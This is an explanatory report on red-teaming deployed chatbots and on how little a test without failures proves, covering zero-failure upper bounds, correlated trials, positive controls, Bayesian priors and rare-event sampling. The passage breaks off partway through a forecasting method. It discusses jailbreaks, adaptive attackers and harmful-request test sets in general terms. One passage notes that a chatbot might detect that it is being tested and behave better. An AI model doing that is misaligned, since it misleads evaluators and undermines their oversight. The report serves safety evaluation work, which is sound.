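# Adversarial testing of deployed chatbots and how much of it shows that failures are rare

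## What adversarial testing measures and what "rare" can mean

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the attempt to make a system produce behaviour that its developer has ruled out. Testers of a chatbot do this mostly by talking to it. They ask for things it should refuse, reword refused requests or put them in a story or a role, and record the replies. Developers test models this way before release and often continue afterwards. Government institutes, specialist firms and journalists also run tests. By 2024, when Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, published the discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms*, every major developer claimed to do some form of red teaming.

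Developers publish the results of adversarial testing in press releases and in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that these results serve as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. A *clean result*, meaning a test in which nobody recorded a failure, is much harder to interpret than a long list of failures. There may have been almost nothing to find, or the testers may have stopped too early, lacked the skill, or looked in the wrong place. Even if they did everything well, "failures are rare" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be worthless for another.

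### The system under test

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates its reply piece by piece with some randomness, so the same message can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next. The public rarely uses the model by itself. The company that runs the chatbot starts every conversation with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on tone, subject matter and what to decline. Filters screen what users type and what the model writes, and can block either. The company may also monitor accounts for signs of abuse across a user's conversations and suspend the account if it finds them. Ofcom notes that outside researchers also risk suspension when they test systems whose developers forbid it.

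All of these layers affect the outcome of a test. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team. They warn that an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss weaknesses in the parts around it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the system prompt and the settings that control the model's randomness as part of the system under test. A failure rate therefore describes only the configuration tested, which is no longer in use once the company rewrites the system prompt.

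### From a written rule to a count

A *failure* is a response or a conversation that breaks a rule written down before the test. Without such a rule, people argue afterwards about whether a bad answer counts as a failure.

Ofcom illustrates the rest of the process with an invented case. A social media service used mainly by children plans to add a chatbot, which might produce content about eating disorders. The service defines such content, with examples of what does and does not count, and brings in an outside specialist. The team then invents users, including a child who asks innocently about food and exercise and a child who is already ill and goes looking for such content. They write attack prompts by hand, use a language model to expand them to 10,000 variations, and feed these to the chatbot. Classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) label the responses, the team works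 out which kinds of attack succeed most often, and the service adds filters before launch. Ofcom estimates that the work would take 143 person-days.

Real exercises vary widely in size. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each (500 to 2,000 hours in total), and Anthropic collected nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 paid crowdworkers over eight months.

The *judge* is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The failure rate calculated from the judge's verdicts depends on the unit being counted. A *turn* is one user message with its reply. A *session* is the whole conversation. A *trial* is the unit that the testers count, which may be one prompt, one conversation or one whole campaign of attacks. Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's published document on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts,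 or 1.2 percent, had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. People outside the company can therefore tell only that the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is between about 0.2 and 1.2 percent.

The opposite mistake is to count too many trials. An *adaptive attacker* is a person or program that adjusts each attempt based on earlier replies, as any competent human tester does. If such a tester sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, Kaur counts them as one trial, and a second trial requires somebody to start from scratch.

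People often use "failure rate" for two different quantities when they describe an attack. The *elicitation probability* is the chance that one fixed prompt produces the failure when the model is sampled once. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack goals that the judge considers met, under a stated number of attempts per goal. Ofcom describes it more simply as the share of prompts that succeed, but the definition has to include the number of attempts, because an attacker who can try a hundred times and keep the best reply will reach more goals against the same chatbot than one who can try only once. Most attacks work on a single request, whereas a *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new attack for every question.

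To interpret a clean result, readers need to know whether the testers would have found the fault if it had been there. The direct way to learn this is to have them attack a *positive control*, a system known to have the fault, in the same way. Their failure to break the real target is useful evidence that it lacks the fault if they break the control nine times in ten, but very weak evidence if they break it one time in ten. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. This is a strange omission, since reporting the number would take little effort.

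### Finding faults and estimating what is left

Software engineers faced the central difficulty decades before there were chatbots to test. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish two purposes of testing. In "debug testing", testers look for faults to repair, concentrating on where they expect to find them. In "operational testing", they run the program on the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and estimate its reliability from the number of failures. Debug testing may well find faults faster, but it gives no technically defensible estimate of the resulting reliability, because its inputs have no known relation to those of real use.

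Testers can find and repair many faults without making a program much more reliable. Suppose a program has ten faults that each cause a failure once in ten million uses, and an eleventh that causes one once in a thousand. If testers find the ten and developers repair them all, users will still meet 99.9 percent of the failures they would have met otherwise. The rate of failures that remains after testing and repair is the *residual failure rate*, and it can't be inferred from the number of repairs. Frankl and colleagues analyse cases of this kind, in which the testing method that finds failures most readily produces the less reliable program. They also construct cases where debug testing produces the more reliable one, so their result is not an argument for abandoning it.

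Two of their assumptions fit chatbots poorly. They measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, not by how severe the consequences are. For a chatbot, a fault that ordinary users never trigger may be the one an attacker wants, and then testers are right to look for it. They also assume that a repair removes the failure. Developers repair a chatbot by retraining it or adding filters, and neither is as certain to work as correcting a line of code. Ofcom cites a 2023 check by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. It found that OpenAI's and Google's chatbots produced as many false narratives as they had five months earlier, although both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards in between.

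OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also distinguishes stress-testing in situations that hardly ever arise from predicting which undesired behaviours will occur in use and how often. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives a rare direct comparison. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether results on difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, predicted whether a given kind of bad output would become more or less common after a new model's release. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers instead replayed ordinary past conversations and let the new model write the next reply, they got 12 of the 13 right. Thirteen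 cases are few, and OpenAI was assessing its own method. Still, the difficult prompts did not reliably predict even the direction of change, although they came from real users, which ought to have favoured them.

Kaur, who rejects the view that safety tests are close to worthless, points out that finding no failures on attack prompts sets no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless someone can justify an assumption that links the two. Such a result can supply an *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent, but only for the kind of input that the testers used. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, state the general rule for software that no testing procedure short of trying every input can prove that a program has no faults. Nobody can try every conversation,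 so more testing of the same sort cannot prove that a chatbot never fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate all the ways a model may fail, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that red teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but that red teams sometimes miss them.

Testers also can't estimate how common a failure is just from finding it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that even after a prompt draws out a harmful response, the team may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again.

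### Three meanings of "rare"

People who call failures rare may mean that the *rate per conversation in ordinary use* is low. The evidence then has to come from conversations like those of people who use the chatbot for recipes, homework or company. Williams and colleagues report their results in this form, as failures per 100,000 turns. OpenAI does not expect this method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

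People who call failures rare may mean that a *determined attacker has a low chance of success within a given budget* of money, hours or attempts. The share of ordinary conversations that go wrong is irrelevant here, because the attacker keeps searching for the worst conversation instead of picking conversations at random. The budget is essential to the claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which a long enough prompt can draw out any output that a model has a nonzero probability of producing. On that view, no chatbot is safe against unlimited effort, and the sensible aim is the usual one in computer security, to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

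Or they may mean that the *total number of failures across the whole deployment* is small. This total is what matters to a regulator or a hospital, and it depends on how many people use the chatbot, which no test of the chatbot can measure.

A chatbot that fails once in 100,000 ordinary conversations has a low failure rate by most standards. A user who had one conversation a day would expect to wait about 270 years for a failure. But if the chatbot held 10 million conversations a day, it would fail about 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. If ten people each used a universal jailbreak once on the same day, and it worked every time, they would add ten failures and raise that day's overall rate from 1 to 1.1 in 100,000. Someone monitoring the average would hardly notice, even though any attacker with the jailbreak would be certain to succeed. A small firm that ran the same chatbot for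 1,000 conversations a day would see an ordinary failure about once in 100 days, and might honestly report that it has no problems with the chatbot.

A behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages, the floor on OpenAI's method, would occur 50 times a day among 10 million daily messages. OpenAI says that red teaming remains necessary for rarer failures, such as one that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a run of a million samples will probably miss.

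Which meaning of "rare" matters depends on the harm. If a chatbot occasionally gives tasteless replies, the rate per conversation is a fair summary. If it sometimes gives dangerous advice to people in distress, the total number of cases matters, because each one involves a person. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when a user with no bad intent comes across it than when someone has worked to extract it. For help with a weapon, one success may be too many, so the useful measure is how much effort an attacker would need to get that help. If a developer writes only that "failures are rare", readers can't tell which of these claims it is making and shouldn't assume the strongest.

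### Four choices that set the worth of a clean result

Whatever the meaning, the people who plan a test make four choices that decide how much a clean result is worth.

- *Effort* is the time, the number of attempts and the computing power that go into the test, and if the testers give up sooner than a real attacker would, their clean result shows little about that attacker.
- *Expertise* covers skill in attacking chatbots as well as knowledge of the subject, because a tester who knows no chemistry may fail to recognise a dangerous answer when it appears.
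- *Session length* is the number of turns that the testers allow, and a test made up of single prompts cannot reveal a failure that develops only over a long conversation.
- *Attack variety* is the range of different methods that the testers try, and a thousand rewordings of one trick carry far less information than a thousand independent attempts.

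## The statistics of a test without failures

### The upper bound from zero failures

A clean result puts a limit on the failure rate, and a few lines of algebra give that limit. Let p be the chance that a single trial ends in failure, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the chances of another. Each trial is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians exclude every p for which that luck had less than a 5 percent chance. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is therefore the p that solves

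(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports an operation without complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10 percent and the exact formula gives 9.5 percent, and the difference shrinks as the number of patients grows.

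Kaur applies the exact formula to AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520 harmful requests. If a chatbot refuses all 520, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. By the same formula, testers need 299 trials without a failure to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 to exclude 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 to exclude 1 in 10,000.

Smaller tests can easily miss such rates. A chatbot that fails on one attack prompt in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, and one that fails on one in 10,000 has a 95 percent chance. A developer that reports "no harmful outputs" after running AdvBench is being accurate, but a chatbot with either of these failure rates would probably produce the same result.

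The "95 percent" means that a chatbot whose true failure rate was at or above the bound would finish the test without a failure at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this chatbot has a 95 percent chance of a failure rate below the bound. Nor is the bound an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower or even zero. Statisticians who want both a lower and an upper limit use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that also works when there are some failures. Four failures in 328 independent trials, for instance, give an interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. With no failures, the lower limit is always zero, and the upper limit for 520 trials is 0.71 percent, compared with 0.57 percent for the one-sided bound, so a developer should state which version it used. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that getting the lower limit above zero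 takes a very large number of samples when harmful outputs are rare.

Combining separate bounds can also overstate the risk, because the pessimism in each one compounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose testers run 300 trials without a failure in each of ten categories of harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent for each category, and the average of the ten bounds is still 1 percent. Pooling all 3,000 trials before applying the rule bounds the average rate across the categories at 0.1 percent, which is ten times lower.

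### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound separates the failure rates that the test excludes from those it doesn't. Someone deciding whether to release the system also wants to know how much less likely it is to be unsafe, given the test result. This depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system was unsafe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means that the test provided no evidence either way.

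Kaur compares an unsafe failure rate p with an acceptable rate of p/2, because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. If n prompts produce no failures, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 520 prompts without a failure give a ratio of 0.07, which should lower a 50 percent prior probability that the system is unsafe to about 7 percent. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.77, which should lower that probability only to 44 percent.

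The number of clean trials needed is roughly −ln(τ)/(p/2), where τ is the factor by which the testers want to multiply the odds. Kaur's figures for four failure rates are these:

| Unsafe failure rate | Clean trials to exclude it at 95 percent | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold | To cut the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
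| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every entry in the top row of the table, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it is enough only to halve the odds.

The cut in the odds to ask for depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who thinks it is a hundred times worse should accept a release only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. If the regulator starts from even odds, that requires a hundredfold cut, shown in the right-hand column.

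Kaur then sets a practical limit of 100,000 trials. Within that limit, a test without failures cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Developers can calculate a sufficient test size in advance for rates above this boundary, but Kaur argues that below it they should stop building larger test sets and support their claims with other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm falls below the boundary, because the rates for harms such as help with chemical or biological weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

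The boundary depends on how the test is set up. If a developer can run a million automated trials, it moves to about 1 in 720,000. It also moves if the acceptable system fails much less than half as often as the unsafe one, because a system that almost never fails is easier to tell apart from a bad one. The second column of the table shows the extreme case, in which the acceptable system never fails. If the judge counts partial answers as failures, the testers are looking for a more common event, and a smaller test may be enough to show that it is rare.

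Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, the clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence. This is less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour the acceptable system. At that rate, an unsafe system would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and an acceptable one two or three times. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure can favour the acceptable system, though not in the summary of the claim. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a single failure favours the unsafe system, and it is 1.7 times as strong as a clean result, which still favours the acceptable one. A failure that the testers can reproduce also shows that the system is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

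The analysis is a single-author preprint. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and claims no novelty for it, and anyone can check the formulas with a calculator. The failure rates in them are assumptions based on limited published data, so the conclusion for any real category of harm is only as reliable as the assumed rate.

### When trials depend on one another

All of these numbers assume independent trials, but trials in a test set are seldom independent, because test makers usually reword each of a modest number of templates many times. If a chatbot detects the trick behind a template, it will probably refuse most of the rewordings, so refusals after the first add little evidence.

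Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ (rho) is the correlation between outcomes within a template. A ρ of 0 means the variants are independent, and a ρ of 1 means they all succeed or fail together. With 25 variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Dividing 520 prompts by 3.4 gives the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts, which raises the upper bound from 0.57 to about 1.9 percent. If ρ were 1, the test would be equivalent to 21 independent trials, and the bound would be about 13 percent.

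This division is a rough guide. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, and Kaur advises against putting the reduced number into the exact formula. The better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template. For 520 clean prompts with the same m and ρ, it gives an upper bound of about 1.2 percent. The division therefore overcorrects here, but ignoring the dependence understates the bound by half. The larger problem in practice is that developers hardly ever publish an estimate of ρ. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a language model's outputs are not always independent, so sampling the same prompt repeatedly does not avoid dependence either.

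Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much dependence between tests can weaken the evidence from passing them. In their model, a program fails any given test with a fixed probability, but a failure makes failure on the next test more or less likely. In the extreme case, every later test has the same result as the first. A program that fails just over once in 10,000 uses could then pass any number of tests with a probability of nearly 0.9999, and a million clean tests would provide no more evidence than one.

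They suggest that something like this could happen for ordinary reasons. The tests may all be unusually easy, or whoever checks the results may be unable to recognise a failure. Chatbot tests run the same risk, because a judge that can't recognise one kind of dangerous answer will keep passing such answers however many tests are run.

### Campaigns, detection rates and positive controls

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only if the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure. An adaptive tester violates the independence assumption by choosing each message in response to the last reply. The messages also share the tester's knowledge, habits and blind spots. If the tester has never thought of one kind of attack, none of a hundred messages will be designed to try it.

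This is why Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If a tester wrongly counts 100 messages as 100 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 percent. When each campaign is one trial, the upper bound on the chance that the next campaign of the same kind will succeed is 95 percent after one unsuccessful campaign. Five unsuccessful campaigns lower the bound to 45 percent, and ten lower it to 26 percent.

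A clean result from excellent testers is clearly some evidence that a system is acceptable. Expert testing looks almost useless on these numbers because the bound doesn't account for how likely the testers were to succeed. Let q1 be the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and q0 the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is then (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). Kaur expresses such ratios in bits, where one bit of evidence halves the odds that the system is unsafe.

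If a team finds failures in 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, the probability that it finds none is 0.1 for an unsafe system and 0.9 for an acceptable one. A test without failures therefore divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if an unsafe system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000.

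A second team might also break unsafe systems 90 percent of the time but break acceptable ones 85 percent of the time, perhaps because its judge counts harmless replies as dangerous. A clean campaign from this team is surprising against either kind of system, and the likeliest explanation may be that the testers performed unusually poorly. The probability of a clean campaign against an unsafe system, divided by the probability against an acceptable one, is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Even five clean campaigns in a row provide only 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single one from the first team. If both teams published their attack success rates against unsafe systems, readers would see 90 percent in each case and could not tell the teams apart.

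A clean result from weak testers is also weak evidence. If a team never breaks an acceptable system but breaks an unsafe one only one time in ten, each clean campaign provides 0.15 bits. The team would need 21 clean campaigns to match the first team's single clean campaign. *Discrimination*, the gap between how often testers break unsafe systems and how often they break acceptable ones, therefore determines how much their clean result is worth.

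Testing the team on a positive control gives an estimate of q1, but a handful of runs leaves that estimate imprecise. If a team breaks the control in five campaigns out of five, the zero-failure formula, applied to the team's misses, shows only that its detection rate is at least 55 percent at 95 percent confidence. With a detection rate of 55 percent and q0 still at 10 percent, a clean campaign against the real target provides only one bit of evidence instead of 3.17. To show a detection rate of at least 90 percent, the team would have to break the control 29 times without a miss, which would be expensive.

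Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using the highest plausible value, a cautious choice because it can understate the strength of the evidence. The control must also resemble the target. If the target detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, testers will do worse against it than against the control, and the formula will overstate the evidence from their clean result. Kaur's detection rates of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 are also illustrations, not measurements of any real team.

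### What software engineers learned about very low failure rates

Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants encountered the limits of testing decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After t0 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is then t0/(t0 + t), so the program has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers must first observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

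Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years if they tested one copy and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once, and a reliable estimate would need many more failures than one.

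Repairing faults as testing finds them does not avoid this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the test records of a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less.

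*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an earlier result that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to ignore the earlier run and start again from zero. In the paper's example, a program that would have been acceptable after about 4,600 uses without a failure needs about 9,200 in all if one of them fails. Chatbot developers who patch a jailbreak and then report a clean retest are making the less cautious choice, and they have less reason to trust a patch than the engineers had.

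Another approach is to combine several imperfect safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli examined this for programs written by separate teams, in a system that fails only if at least two programs make a mistake on the same input. If each of three programs fails once in 10,000 hours, and they fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But if joint failures really occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show none, and the engineers would wrongly accept the lower figure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer who multiplies a chatbot's failure rate by its filter's also assumes independence, although a request phrased to get past one may get past the other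 too.

The precedent doesn't carry over to chatbots unchanged. Hardly anyone requires a chatbot to fail less than once in a billion hours, and testers can run many copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast, cheap computers had made much longer tests feasible. They also denied having ever set a fixed numerical limit, which some readers had attributed to them, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. When long tests are feasible, they wrote, the doubt shifts to the test equipment and to the means of deciding whether an output is correct, which for chatbots is the judge.

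However, the benefit of fast testing depends on how often the system is used. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a month, and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, could be checked to their aircraft standard in 16 days. But if a popular chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, a test of 100,000 conversations covers less than 15 minutes of its use. Developers who need to know about rarer events therefore try to extrapolate from rates they can observe.

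### What prior evidence can add

The standard reply is that assessors don't have to rely on testing alone. They may also know how the developers built the system, how its predecessors behaved in use and what other examinations have found. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge. They express their belief about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and then use a fixed rule to update it with the test results. This gives them the probability that the system's failure rate is below a given figure, which is usually the kind of answer people want.

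A favourable prior reduces the testing needed. One of Salako and Zhao's example priors gives a 63 percent chance, before any test, that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses. An assessor who holds this prior can raise that chance to 95 percent after about 20,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. The prior in effect replaces 10,000 clean trials, so the assessor ought to have other evidence of about that weight.

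For very demanding claims, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one typical case, that observer must have put the chance at 46 percent before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

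A developer's good record seldom justifies such strong initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion of a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n. For this observer, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92 percent, which leaves an 8 percent chance that the next product misses its target. Even this figure assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, which is generous for a new generation of language models.

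Assessors can't avoid the issue by choosing a prior that expresses no opinion, because several such priors exist and they give different results. With no failures in 520 trials, a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives an expected failure rate of 0.19 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being "candid" instead of conservative, by openly putting all the available information into the prior. It says that deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when somebody uses them in a later calculation.

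Salako and Muhammad take the cautious side by letting the assessor state only a few beliefs, such as the chance that the failure rate lies below certain values, and then using the worst prior that fits them. In one example, an assessor with a uniform prior needs about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also be free of failures. An assessor who commits to only three facts about that prior needs about 46,900. Most of the original conclusion's apparent strength came from other details of the prior, which the assessor might not be able to defend. Salako and Muhammad concede that even a few stated beliefs strongly influence the result when failure rates are very low.

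I would side with caution in safety assessment, at least when the developer supplies the prior, because the developer also wants to release the product.

Cautious assessors can also allow for the possibility that the tests are not independent. Salako and Zhao considered hypothetical assessors who saw a 5 percent chance that the tests were positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence in the program rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same pattern.

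A very long run without failures can lower confidence in a program because even a good program, if its failure rate is not zero, should eventually fail when the tests are independent. The longer it goes without failing, the more plausible it becomes that the tests cannot reveal a failure. This effect depends on the assessor giving no weight to the possibility that the program is perfect, and Salako and Zhao found in preliminary work that it is much weaker without that restriction. It is hard to believe that a chatbot is perfect, so an assessor who sees an extremely long run without failures should spend the next part of the budget on a positive control, to check that the test can detect a failure at all.

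## Repeated-sampling experiments and very rare failures

### One prompt, many replies

A chatbot's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that draws one refusal may still have an elicitation probability (its chance of producing a failure in a single reply) well above zero. Suppose this probability is 1 in 100 for one prompt and 1 in 10,000 for another. A tester who samples each prompt once will almost certainly get two refusals and record both as safe. With 100 samples of each, the tester has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure from the first prompt and a 1 percent chance of seeing one from the second.

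Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much risk testers can miss by checking only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five models that anyone can download. For each request, they generated one reply by always choosing the model's most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. A judge model scored all the replies.

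| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one likeliest reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples changed which model looked safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more than 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful replies to more.

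Judge errors could account for part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63 percent of the requests even if the model never failed. For Olmo-3-7B, however, the judge flagged replies to only 17.9 percent of the requests. If its false alarms were spread evenly, their rate was at most about 1 in 50,000 for that model, though it may differ for others.

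*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared ordinary benchmark practice with Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST). The study used about 225 prompts, five from each risk category in the public benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater first took three replies per prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The deeper test took 100 replies per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

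With three replies each, 81.7 percent of the prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Three clean replies are weak evidence about any single prompt, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent. For most prompts the estimated rate settled only after 20 to 50 replies, and the estimated rates of models with similar benchmark scores then differed by up to a factor of two. In a separate calibration run on the Gemma model, 5.5 percent of replies failed even at temperature 0, the least random setting, compared with 7.6 percent at temperature 1. Broadwater counted incoherent replies as failures along with harmful ones, so not all of these are safety failures in the usual sense.

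If replies are independent, the share of failures among three replies is the same on average as among 100, only less precise. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests systematically underestimate the failure rate is therefore too strong. However, more sampling increases the number of prompts that have failed at least once, so shallow tests are poor at identifying which prompts are unsafe, even when their average over many prompts is about right.

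### Estimating very small probabilities

Direct sampling quickly requires more computation as failures get rarer, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too low to estimate this way. Failures this rare still matter for a heavily used chatbot. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

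Angell and colleagues estimated failure rates with *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal state to make harmful replies more common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely it was in the original model relative to the altered one, so a reply a thousand times more likely in the altered model counted as one thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples then estimates the original model's failure rate. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

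If the altered model hardly ever writes some kind of harmful reply that the original can write, a modest sample will probably miss it and the method's estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000. Outside testers of a finished chatbot usually can't use the method because they have no access to the model's internal state or to the exact probabilities of its replies.

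Other methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. An event that requires four successive steps, each with a chance of 1 in 100 given the one before, has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and testers can estimate each step from a few hundred samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically use signals inside it to shift effort towards unfinished replies that seem to be heading for a failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with direct sampling.

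All these methods measure the risk of a prompt that the testers already have, but the developer also needs to know about prompts that users haven't sent yet.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment would be. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models. Their method has five steps.

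1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
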